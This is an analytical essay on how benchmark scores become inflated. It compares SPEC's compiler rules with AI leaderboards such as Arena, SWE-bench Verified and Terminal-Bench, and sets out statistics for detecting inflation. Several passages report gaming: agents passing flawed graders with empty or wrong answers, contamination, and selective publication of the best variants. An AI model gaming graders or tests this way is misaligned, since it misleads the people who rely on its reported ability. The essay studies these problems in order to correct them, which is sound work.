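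Some of the gain is real. A laboratory that runs one simulation for months may well spend a week finding the best settings for it, so the peak result could be its better guide. For most other buyers, the base result is closer to the performance they will get.

A small gap is weak evidence that a vendor hasn't tuned for the benchmark, because the vendor can build a trick into the compiler that works with the common settings, as Sun did for art and Intel did for xalancbmk. That raises the base score and narrows the gap. To address such tricks, SPEC needed a rule about what the compiler does as well as how testers set it.

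### The benchmark special rule

In the CPU 2017 rules as of August 2020, SPEC treated every published result as a claim that the methods used to produce it also improved performance on programs outside the suites. SPEC admitted that legitimate optimizations were sometimes hard to distinguish from benchmark-specific ones, and it gave no measurement for telling them apart.

For CPU 2026, SPEC added a definition of "benchmark special" and four tests. A benchmark special is a performance method "artificially or narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark" in a way that doesn't reasonably apply to independently written real programs. No compliant result, base or peak, may use one.

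Test A covers direct evidence of benchmark-specific tuning. A method meets the test if it detects SPEC's names, file paths or symbols, if the compiler contains parts of a benchmark's code or data, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from a benchmark before compilation. The last criterion closely resembles the reason SPEC gave for its xalancbmk ruling two years earlier. Trying many compiler settings to find the best ones does not count as such evidence.

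Test B requires showing that the method is useful elsewhere. The method must speed up at least one piece of an independently written, real program by more than 1.75%, based on the median of ten runs with the method on and off.

A method that meets only test A is a benchmark special, and one that meets only test B is not. If a method meets both or neither, the committee uses its judgement, guided by tests C and D. Test C lists signs of a special, such as conditions so specific that no real program would reasonably satisfy them. Test D lists signs of a legitimate method, such as working on very different pieces of code or having been accepted by the developers of a community compiler. Another sign is that any constants built into the method, such as the tile size in cache blocking, are close to the best choice for at least one real program.

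The 1.75% threshold is high enough to exclude most measurement noise. If a program's running time varies by 1% from run to run, the difference between two medians of ten runs has a standard error of about half a percent, so a useless method would rarely pass. A company that tried it on several thousand pieces of code might still find one on which it passed by luck. SPEC reserves the right to review the code and inputs, so it could repeat the measurement on that piece.

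Test B is a lenient guard against inflation, though. Suppose a method makes one of the 14 integer programs three times as fast and speeds up one piece of a real program by 2%. It meets test B, and unless someone can also demonstrate test A, SPEC allows it. The suite's score rises by 8% (3^(1/14) ≈ 1.08). If that piece of code takes up a tenth of the real program's running time, the real program runs 0.2% faster.

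The rule would clearly allow cache blocking, which inflated scores on SPEC's first suite through the matrix300 program. It can exclude dishonest methods, but it can't correct a suite that gives too much weight to one simple program.

Something similar may already be happening to CPU 2026. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compared versions 20 and 22 of LLVM, a widely used open compiler, on three systems. The newer version sped up 750.sealcrypto, which runs queries on encrypted data, by 63% on an Intel chip, 90% on an AMD chip and 129% on an Nvidia chip. Overall integer scores rose by 4% to 6.5%. Because the overall score is a geometric mean of 14 benchmarks, sealcrypto accounts for about 3.6 points of the roughly 4% rise on the Intel chip (1.63^(1/14) ≈ 1.036). ServeTheHome couldn't identify which change to LLVM was responsible. Since the change is in a community compiler, it would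 probably count as legitimate, but a buyer who doesn't query encrypted data should expect hardly any benefit.

### Enforcement by competitors

SPEC's rules depend on the tester being honest. SPEC has no independent auditor for its processor benchmarks, and a company that follows the rules may publish a result without submitting it for review.

Other requirements make cheating easier to catch. A company must describe everything that affects performance, use products that ordinary customers can obtain, and make the result reproducible. If it publishes a score elsewhere, any SPEC member can request the full record. The company must supply the record within ten working days, and it then becomes public. In SPEC's example, a company advertises a score of 1,000, and the record shows that it used 50 chips. A competitor can then point out that its own machine scores 999 with 25 chips. SPEC can also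 require a company to repeat a test or make an optimization more general.

The vendors whose products SPEC's benchmarks measure therefore do much of the checking. In 1995, the SPEC group responsible for the processor suites included more than 30 computer vendors, systems integrators, publishers and consultants. SPEC now lists vendors, universities and researchers among its members, and its announcement of CPU 2026 described the suites as a collaboration between "competing organizations".

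This is a conflict of interest, but rivalry gives each company a reason to expose the others. Motorola found Intel's eqntott error, and Hewlett-Packard proposed the baseline rules. Rivalry works less well against a practice that benefits every company. Per-program tuning spread until vendors accepted it as normal, and a company that objected would have had to give up its own inflated scores or persuade all the others to change at once. A mandatory base result solved that problem by applying to every company at the same time.

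### The best of 27

AI developers can test many versions of a model and publish the best score, a problem that SPEC's rules address only indirectly. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Because visitors keep writing new requests, a developer can't simply have a model memorize the test.

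Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model 1 beats model 2 depends on the difference between their ratings:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 17 points to about 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that Meta tested 27 private variants in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March. Developers could keep the results of unreleased variants private. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but Arena didn't dispute that private testing took place.

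Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and their measured ratings differ only by chance. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability that every variant's error is below x standard errors is Φ(x)²⁷, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The largest error is then about two standard errors on average. By publishing the highest-rated variant, the developer gets a score that is on average about two standard errors too high, without improving anything or breaking any rule about training.

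The size of this bonus in Arena points depends on the number of votes. A rating based on n votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points, ignoring ties.

| Equal variants tested | Expected bonus, in standard errors | Bonus with 1,000 votes each | Bonus with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
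| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the site. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

### Arena's reply

Arena correctly responded that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. The ratings differed by 17 points, with margins of about 20, so the gap is ordinary chance variation. But this overlap doesn't answer the main criticism, because a developer who can choose which of two chance results to publish still benefits.

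Arena had a better objection to the paper's simulation of private testing. In one passage, testing 20 variants raised the best score by around 50 points, and in another, testing 10 raised it by around 100. Arena said the size of the increase depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It estimated a bonus of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. The accompanying technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argued that the simulation did not distinguish between choosing a better model and choosing a lucky one.

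The best variant can lead both because it is better and because it was lucky. If variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of τ and the measurement error is σ, the best of 27 is expected to score about 2√(τ² + σ²) above the family's average. The fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that √(τ² + σ²) is about 27 points. With 3,000 votes, σ is about 6 points, so around 95% of the gain would come from picking a better model. Arena was right on this point, and luck in private testing probably inflates ratings by 10 or 20 points at most.

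Singh and colleagues' complaint about fairness doesn't depend on luck, however, because a developer who can measure 27 variants against Arena's voters is more likely to find one the voters like than a developer who submits a single model. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories and believed that only certain companies knew about the option. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everybody. LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, did describe anonymous testing of unreleased models in that month's policy (LMSYS, 2024). But Arena also promised to state explicitly that every developer could test multiple variants, so the earlier wording had presumably left some doubt.

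### Llama 4

Extra votes correct for luck, but they don't help if the model on the leaderboard differs from the one people can use. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena with an experimental version that differed from the public one. Users were puzzled because the model seemed worse to them than some ranked below it, according to the article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

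In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the public version to the site. The experimental model's rating may have been accurate, since people did prefer its answers, but it was misleading because readers took it as evidence about the public version, which was a different model.

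The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said Llama 4's benchmark results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This resembles the 1993 complaint about compiler settings but is more serious, because the vendors who tuned each program separately at least tested one machine and disclosed their settings. Someone who buys access to one model can't get the best score on every benchmark if each score came from a different model.

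### How Arena changed its rules

In May 2025, LMArena revised its policy so that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score would be marked provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. New votes remove the part of the score that came from luck, because nobody used them to select the model, but they remove it fully only if LMArena leaves the old votes out of the final rating.

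Arena's policy of April 30, 2026 extends the provisional mark to any model that was tested anonymously before release. It also deals with the Llama 4 problem when Arena publishes a score before the public release, by requiring the developer to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if that confirmation turns out to be false. The table compares the policy with the five changes that Singh and colleagues recommended.

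| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Results for unreleased models still go privately to the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Multiple variants allowed, subject to the site's capacity |
| Remove open and proprietary models in equal shares | No such requirement |
| Choose models for contests so as to reduce uncertainty in the rankings | Usually equal chances, with more contests for new and leading models |
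| List all removed models | Adopted |

Arena therefore chose to correct published scores and leave private testing largely unrestricted. That is a reasonable way to deal with luck, but private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. Dominguez argues in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* that limits on private testing would preserve the advantage of companies that had already collected a lot of data, and that Arena should instead release everything to everyone. This would be fairer, but it would also help every developer tune for Arena's voters. All their scores might then be inflated by similar amounts, which would leave the rankings intact but make progress look faster than it is.

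Arena also has a commercial conflict of interest, because it sells evaluations in the industry whose products it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, and that every major AI laboratory used the leaderboard. At SPEC, vendors help write the rules that apply to them. Neither arrangement proves that any result is biased. SPEC's members can demand the full record of a competitor's result, but Arena's rules give developers no such right over one another's private tests.

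### Selection on fixed benchmarks

The calculation for 27 variants overstates the effect of luck when all of them answer the same questions. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so the errors in their scores are correlated and chance creates smaller differences between them. If the correlation between any two variants' errors is ρ, the bonus from picking the highest score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

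Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimated that testing 27 related variants calls for the same statistical threshold as testing 5 to 19 independent ones. The correlation between variants' scores is hard for outsiders to determine. In one family of small models, the correlation for the overall score was 0.46 if the random variation came from drawing different questions, and 0.92 if it came from drawing different subjects for MMLU, the test of academic knowledge. Picking the best of 27 equally able variants would raise the score by an expected 1.5 standard errors or so in the first case and about 0.6 in the second.

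Published leads are often too small to show which model is better, whether or not there was hidden selection. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models with published weights. In 391 of the pairs, the higher model's lead was within ordinary sampling error, even assuming no hidden selection.

A leaderboard also produces regressional Goodhart by itself, because the top entries tend to be lucky as well as good. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the entries on each sample, and measured how far the winner's sample score exceeded its score on the full set. After scaling the result to the full 500 tasks, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The record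 rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

They checked the method on 14 benchmarks by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring the winner on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks, so it wouldn't detect a contaminated model that did well on every sample.

### What an AI result should disclose

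Xu and colleagues propose that leaderboards publish corrected scores and a range of plausible ranks for each model. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 entries would share the top tier. This would help readers interpret small differences, but they also need to know how the developer obtained the score. In January 2026, NIST still described consistent evaluation practices as just emerging, so it is useful to compare SPEC's requirements with what an AI equivalent would need.

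| SPEC requires | An AI equivalent | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| All compiler settings, with explanations | The full prompt and the model's settings | Prompt wording changed GPT-5's pass rate on one set of impossible tasks from 92% to 1% |
| Versions of the compiler and other software | The scaffold and tools | Changing the scaffold moved Kimi K2 Thinking's SWE-bench Verified score by up to 15% |
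| The median of three runs, or the slower of two | The number of attempts and how the evaluator chose among them | A model with a 50% chance per attempt solves 94% of tasks if the best of four independent attempts counts |
| The number and type of chips | Computing time and cost per task | Four attempts cost about four times as much as one |
| A system that customers can obtain | The exact version of the model, and whether it is on sale | Llama 4 Maverick |
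| No equivalent | The method used to search for contamination, and how many planted leaks it catches | A search that misses most leaks says little about whether a model saw the test |

AI developers could also report both base and peak scores. For a base score, a developer would use one released model with the same scaffold, general instructions and number of attempts on every benchmark. For a peak score, it could adjust these for each benchmark and disclose the changes. Suppose developer X scores 62% base and 78% peak, while developer Y scores 66% and 70%. X would lead if both published only their peak scores, but Y's model would probably be better for a customer who doesn't plan to spend weeks adjusting it.

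Giving every developer's model the same scaffold could favour one company, because models may do best with tools that resemble those they were trained with. SPEC lets Intel and IBM each choose a compiler and then hold it constant across the programs, and the same approach would suit AI models.

### Applying the benchmark special tests to AI training

The rule on benchmark specials is harder to apply to AI evaluation. An experiment by Singh and colleagues is a good test case. They trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data, replacing some of the ordinary examples with conversations from Arena. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests judged by another AI model, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data had limited benefit on other tasks. The question here is only whether this training would count as a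 special for ArenaHard, so Arena's fair objection that ArenaHard isn't the live site doesn't affect it.

Under test A, a committee would look for benchmark material inside the method. It could search the training conversations for ArenaHard's requests, though it might miss reworded ones. It couldn't read the model to find a rule that recognises the benchmark, as it could with a compiler, because what the model has learned is spread across billions of numbers. The condition about information obtainable only from the benchmark is also unclear, because ArenaHard's requests resemble those on Arena, but people type similar requests into chatbots every day.

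Test B is to switch the method off and measure the difference. An engineer can do this with a compiler in minutes. For a training method, someone has to train a second model without it, as Singh and colleagues did with small models. Training a second leading model could be extremely expensive, and a result from a small model might not apply to a leading one.

The 1.75% threshold doesn't suit AI evaluation either. For a model that scores 80%, an improvement of that size is 1.4 percentage points. Detecting it at two standard errors would take about 6,500 tasks per model if the results were independent, more than most benchmarks have. But a developer who could choose the task after training would nearly always pass, because training on almost any large collection of text will improve some real task by 1.4 points.

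Tests C and D still require judgement. If ArenaHard is supposed to measure general ability, limited benefit elsewhere suggests that the training is a special. If it is supposed to measure how much people like a chatbot's answers, the training may be a legitimate way to improve. SPEC can partly avoid this question because a faster program is faster for anyone who runs it, but people disagree about what makes an answer better.

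The rule also sets no limit on losses elsewhere, although training for one test can make a model worse at other tasks. Suppose a method adds 12 points to a benchmark and 3 points to a real task, such as summarizing reports, but lowers nine other real tasks by 2 points each. It would meet test B because of the gain in summarizing alone. A version of the test for AI could require an average gain across a set of independent tasks chosen before training. This method would fail on the ten real tasks, with an average loss of 1.5 points.

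## How early each kind of evidence gives warning

A rule against narrow tuning has no effect until somebody notices the tuning. That took a few weeks in one of the five cases below and about two years in another. In the other three, nobody has established when the inflation began.

### Five cases by date

| Case | Benchmark released | Inflation began | First public sign | Official action | Last common use |
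|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matrix300 | October 1989 | Unknown, by autumn 1991 | Autumn 1991 | January 1992: SPEC's new suite omits it | About January 1994 |
| eqntott | October 1989 | Unknown | 1995, possibly June 1993 | August 1995: SPEC's new suite omits it | Early 1996 or later |
| xalancbmk | June 2017 | By 2022 | February 2024 | February 2024: SPEC marks the results | November 2026, when SPEC retired the suite |
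| Geekbench 6 | February 2023 | March 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026: warning; April 2026: detection | Still in use |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | Unknown | By July 2025 | February 2026: OpenAI stops reporting scores | Still in use, with warnings |

The first warning about matrix300 came from an uneven score. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks* notes that the ninefold jump appeared in SPEC's own reports from the autumn of 1991. Slater dates the trade press's account to December 18, and SPEC released a suite without matrix300 a month later. The old scores remained in circulation even after June 1993, when SPEC began to consider the 1989 suite obsolete. A widely shared list from January 1994, the *specmark table*, still included them for comparisons with older machines, but strongly discouraged their use.

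The eqntott case is harder to date. In June 1993, SPEC published an IBM result in which eqntott had a ratio of 53.9 and the other five integer programs ranged from 34.0 to 43.0. On a logarithmic scale, eqntott's ratio is more than three standard deviations above the mean of the other five. But five programs give a poor estimate of the normal spread, and a reader who picked out the highest program in each suite would see a gap this large by chance in roughly one suite in ten. Convincing evidence came in 1995, from Glaeser's altered copies. By then SPEC had left eqntott out of its new suite, so its members presumably knew about the problem before the public did.

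Weicker adds that SPEC might have withdrawn eqntott from the existing suite if a new suite had not been nearly ready. The new suite didn't stop the inflation either. Every result that Intel had to correct in January 1996 dated from September 1995 or later, after the new suite came out.

Inspection probably exposed the xalancbmk optimization, although SPEC hasn't explained how anyone found it. For Geekbench, the first evidence was Intel's disclosure in its guide for reviewers, as HotHardware reported. Within weeks, Primate Labs put a warning on every result from a chip the tool supports, but it needed another month to detect the tool itself.

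For SWE-bench Verified, inspection again gave the earliest warning. By July 2025, researchers had examined solutions that passed the tests and found that some were wrong. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), these errors had made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect. OpenAI says it first saw signs of contamination in its own models, for example when GPT-5.2 solved tasks that should have been almost impossible. This was a search for outliers among single tasks instead of whole benchmarks, and it took a lot of work because engineers had to establish which tasks were nearly impossible.

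Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Willison (2026) still described SWE-bench as a benchmark that AI companies "love to list" when they release models (*SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Epoch AI now labels the Verified set "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, but still lists it.

Neither new test items nor a comparison with real work gave the first warning in any of the five cases. This is only weak evidence against those methods, because far more people read published scores than write new tests. The five cases are also a biased sample, since they are famous because somebody caught them. Inflation that raises every score in a suite by the same amount leaves no outlier, so many such cases may have gone unnoticed.

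The bias also makes the delays look shorter than they are. Suppose ten benchmarks start to inflate in January 2020, and evaluators notice five after one year and the other five after nine. A list of known cases drawn up in 2024 would show an average delay of one year, but the true average is five.

### Cost, speed and false alarms

| Evidence | Cost | Earliest warning | Typical false alarm | Blind spot |
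|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' marketing choices | Almost nothing | Usually years late | A company drops a number for commercial reasons | Inflated scores that every company likes |
| Uneven scores | Minutes, if individual scores are public | The day results appear | A useful optimization or a real speciality | Gains shared by all tests, or a weak score raised to the average |
| Altered copies | Days | As soon as evaluators can run the system | The alteration makes the items harder | Narrow methods that survive the alteration |
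| Fresh items | Weeks or months of writing and checking | Soon after a system's release, if the items are ready | The new items are harder | Drift, and training on the style of the test |
| Inspection | Hours to months, often with privileged access | Whenever somebody looks | A leak that added no points | Reworded leaks, and anything a transcript omits |
| Comparison with real work | Months | Usually last | Users change which tasks they delegate | Work outside the comparison |

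Evaluators can use the methods that take little work to decide where to use the ones that take more. An evaluator who follows forty benchmarks can look for outliers in all of them every week, but can probably produce fresh items for only two or three.

Publishers of audits rarely measure their false alarms, but Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did in *Benchmarks as Software*. They had AI agents look for faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The agents read each task, transcripts of earlier attempts and complaints from users, then proposed repairs for the benchmark's maintainers to review. The maintainers eventually repaired 28 tasks.

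Measured against that list, the agents' flags had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. The agents flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 needed repair, and missed 8 faulty ones. Flagging tasks at random would have been right 31% of the time. The agents' advantage may be smaller than it looks, because they helped find the faults on the list. Buchanan and colleagues therefore describe the method as a way to decide what people should examine.

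The AI auditors were worst at noticing tasks that had stopped working because a software package or website had changed. A simple way to find these tasks is to rerun each one's reference solution. If the solution no longer passes, the task is broken, whatever any model scores on it. An evaluator could do this every week without writing new items, though it won't expose a test that accepts wrong answers.

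Checks before release are not enough. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had gone through human review, AI audits and attempts to exploit its tests, but within months its users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks.

### When the evidence disagrees

Altered copies may lower scores while fresh tests leave the ranking intact, as in this invented example.

| Model | Public test | Altered copies | Fresh items |
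|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 82% | 84% |
| B | 85% | 77% | 79% |

Someone who wants the better model should choose A on any of the three tests. But someone who can tolerate at most 12 errors in 100 problems would accept A on the public test and reject it on the fresh items. These results support using the benchmark to compare the models but undermine using it to check whether a model meets an error limit. Whether the lower scores are also evidence of inflation depends on how hard the fresh items are.

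The ImageNet results looked much like this. On the renumbered GSM8K questions, some models' scores fell more than others', which casts more doubt on a ranking, though chance and harder arithmetic explain some of the differences.

Repairing a benchmark can also change scores without changing the ranking much. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench before and after the repairs. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.958, and an agent that had scored 60% typically rose to about 64.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's scaffold, gained over 7 points more than this pattern predicts and climbed three places. The two weakest agents lost ground. Most of the repaired tasks were hard ones, which weak agents rarely solve even when the tests work.

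Evidence about SWE-bench Verified points to errors in both directions. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect solutions, which makes scores too high. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in tasks that make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and most of those faults make scores too low. The net effect differs from one model to another.

### How many items a monitor needs

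An evaluator who wants to use fresh items as an alarm has to decide how many to write. Suppose a model scores about 80% on a public test, and the evaluator wants to detect whether it does 5 points worse on fresh items. Each set needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

items, where p is the accuracy and δ is the gap. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means that chance will trigger an alarm one time in twenty when there is no gap. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the evaluator will detect a real gap of size δ four times in five.

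With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, n is 7.84 × 0.32 / 0.0025, or about 1,000 items in each set. Detecting a 10-point gap takes only about 250, because doubling the gap divides the required number by four. Many benchmarks are too small to detect a 5-point gap reliably. With 198 public questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, and 198 fresh ones, an evaluator could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more. With 500 in each set, the size of SWE-bench Verified, the smallest reliably detectable gap is about 7 points.

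The evaluator can reduce the number of items needed by matching each fresh item to a public item of similar difficulty and testing one model on both. The model will tend to get both items in a pair right or both wrong, so some of the noise cancels out. If ρ is the correlation between the two results in a pair, the number of pairs needed is roughly n × (1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 500 pairs.

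For example, the model might answer only the public version correctly in 53 of the 500 pairs and only the fresh version correctly in 28. The gap is then 25 pairs, or 5 percentage points, which is about 2.8 standard errors (25/√(53 + 28)).

Pairing helps less when the problems are poorly matched. People may judge two problems equally hard when one is much harder for a model, and if ρ is only 0.2, the evaluator needs about 800 pairs. Some items will also be rejected. At GSM1k's rejection rate, the evaluator would have to write about 875 items to get 500 usable ones.

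Even a well-matched set may be slightly harder on average. The evaluator can subtract the gap for a control model that can't have seen the public items, but that gap is noisy too. If the two models' gaps are equally noisy and independent, the evaluator needs twice as many pairs, or about 1,000 when ρ is 0.5. The evaluator can avoid this doubling by randomly dividing one pool of new items and publishing only half, but must do so before releasing the benchmark.

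### A threshold fixed in advance

Repeated checks produce false alarms. An evaluator who tests a different model each month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²) if none of the scores is inflated. The problem gets worse if the evaluator decides how large a gap is worrying after seeing the results.

To keep the chance of any false alarm in the year to about 5%, the evaluator can test each model at a significance level of 5% divided by twelve, or about 0.4%. This replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.87. With ρ = 0.5, detecting a 5-point gap then takes about 880 pairs instead of 500, and the check raises an alarm when the gap exceeds about 3.9 points. If the evaluator kept 500 pairs, the threshold would rise to about 5.1 points, and the check would miss a real 5-point gap slightly more than half the time.

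Before the first test, the evaluator should publish the threshold, the number of checks, and what will happen after an alarm. A sensible response is to inspect the model's transcripts and test it on a second set of fresh items, since either contamination or a badly matched first set could have caused the alarm.

### Checklists for people who build benchmarks

In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed ways to check AI benchmarks, including some for finding faults in a benchmark's design. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and that 53% offered any evidence of validity. They turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark builders, with steps such as defining what they are measuring and choosing representative items.

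The checklist covers many ways a score can mislead, but applying it takes judgement. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Bean and colleagues also didn't follow the benchmarks over time to see whether those with weaker designs lost validity sooner.

The checklist by Zhu and colleagues is for checking whether an agent can succeed at a benchmark's tasks only if it has the ability being tested, and whether the grader passes only agents that succeed. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they checked, seven had faults in their tasks and seven had faults in their graders. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the time and beat an agent based on GPT-4o.

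They also used the checklist on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, while its builders were still developing it, and reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. This is good evidence that a checklist can find faults before they mislead the public. It doesn't show whether the checklist can identify which sound benchmarks will later have inflated scores.

### Indices of benchmark health

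Other proposals calculate a warning from published scores. Akhtar and colleagues use a saturation index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with measurement error. They also looked for properties associated with saturation, and found that a benchmark's age and number of test items had the most consistent relationship with it. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

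The effect of test size is partly built into the index. If the top model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88%, the index is 0.98 for a test of 100 items and 0.82 for a test of 10,000, because a larger test has a smaller expected error. The finding that private tests saturate about as much as public ones is also uncertain, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, propose tracking how many independent ways systems differ on a benchmark. They calculate

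effective dimensionality = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the share of the variation between systems that one component explains. If three components explain 70%, 20% and 10%, the result is about 1.9. SWE-bench Verified had a value of 7.9 across 134 agents, and the value fell by 17% from earlier agents to later ones. A fall might mean that newer agents succeed and fail on the same tasks because they have all seen the same solutions, but it might also mean that developers have adopted similar scaffolds. Sha and Zhao published the figure in March 2026, a month after OpenAI had abandoned the benchmark.

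Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, rank 158 benchmarks by how well they separate models, how much room they leave for improvement, and how many capable models have reported scores on them. To validate the index, they compared seven benchmarks already known to be saturated, which averaged 0.225, with five in active use at the frontier, which averaged 0.605. They call this "face validity", which is fair, since saturated benchmarks should score low on an index that measures remaining room for improvement.

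The index includes a forecast, which extends each benchmark's recent trend by 30 days. But the forecast makes up only about 7% of the total weight, and changing the number of days hardly affects the ranking. The validation doesn't test whether the forecasts came true.

A benchmark can also rank high in this index despite a serious fault. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, ranked second, although Zhu, Jin and colleagues had found in 2025 that an agent could score 100% on it without completing any of the jobs. Its maintainers may have corrected this since, and the published scores may all be legitimate. But no component of the index would detect such a fault, and a wide spread of scores counts in a benchmark's favor even if uneven tuning produced it.

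### When to retire a benchmark

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven reasons to repair or retire a benchmark, including saturation, contamination and a high rate of wrong answers in the answer key. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend a public report, notices to users, and a way for the benchmark's builders to appeal. They deliberately set no numerical thresholds, so two evaluators with the same evidence could follow the procedure and reach opposite decisions.

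Any fixed threshold may need frequent revision. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, chose its questions so that the models available on August 24 would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. By October 14, 22 of the 108 models on its public leaderboard had scored above that range. Scores ranged from zero to 91.6%, so the test still separated models well, and retiring it for leaving its intended range would have discarded a useful benchmark after seven weeks.

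*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) presents a formal model in which scores become noisier as a benchmark's validity declines. This result follows almost directly from the model's definition of validity, and it doesn't predict when the decline will start.

### Predicting a loss before anyone knows of it

None of these proposals has been shown to predict a loss of validity before evaluators know about it. The audit of Terminal-Bench comes closest because its rates of false alarms and misses have been measured, but only for faults that were already present.

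Researchers could run such a test on old data. They would take the leaderboards as they stood in July 2025, calculate each index without later information, and list the benchmarks it would have flagged. They would then compare the list with the benchmarks that evaluators had repaired, marked or abandoned by the end of 2026. Suppose evaluators had repaired, marked or abandoned 6 of 60 benchmarks, and an index had flagged 12, including 4 of those 6. Flagging 12 at random would catch at least 4 of the 6 only about 1% of the time.

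Old leaderboards are incomplete, and the comparison would have the same bias as the five cases above. If the index correctly flagged a benchmark whose inflation nobody had yet discovered, the comparison would count that as a false alarm. The index should also have to outperform a much simpler rule, such as flagging the oldest benchmarks.
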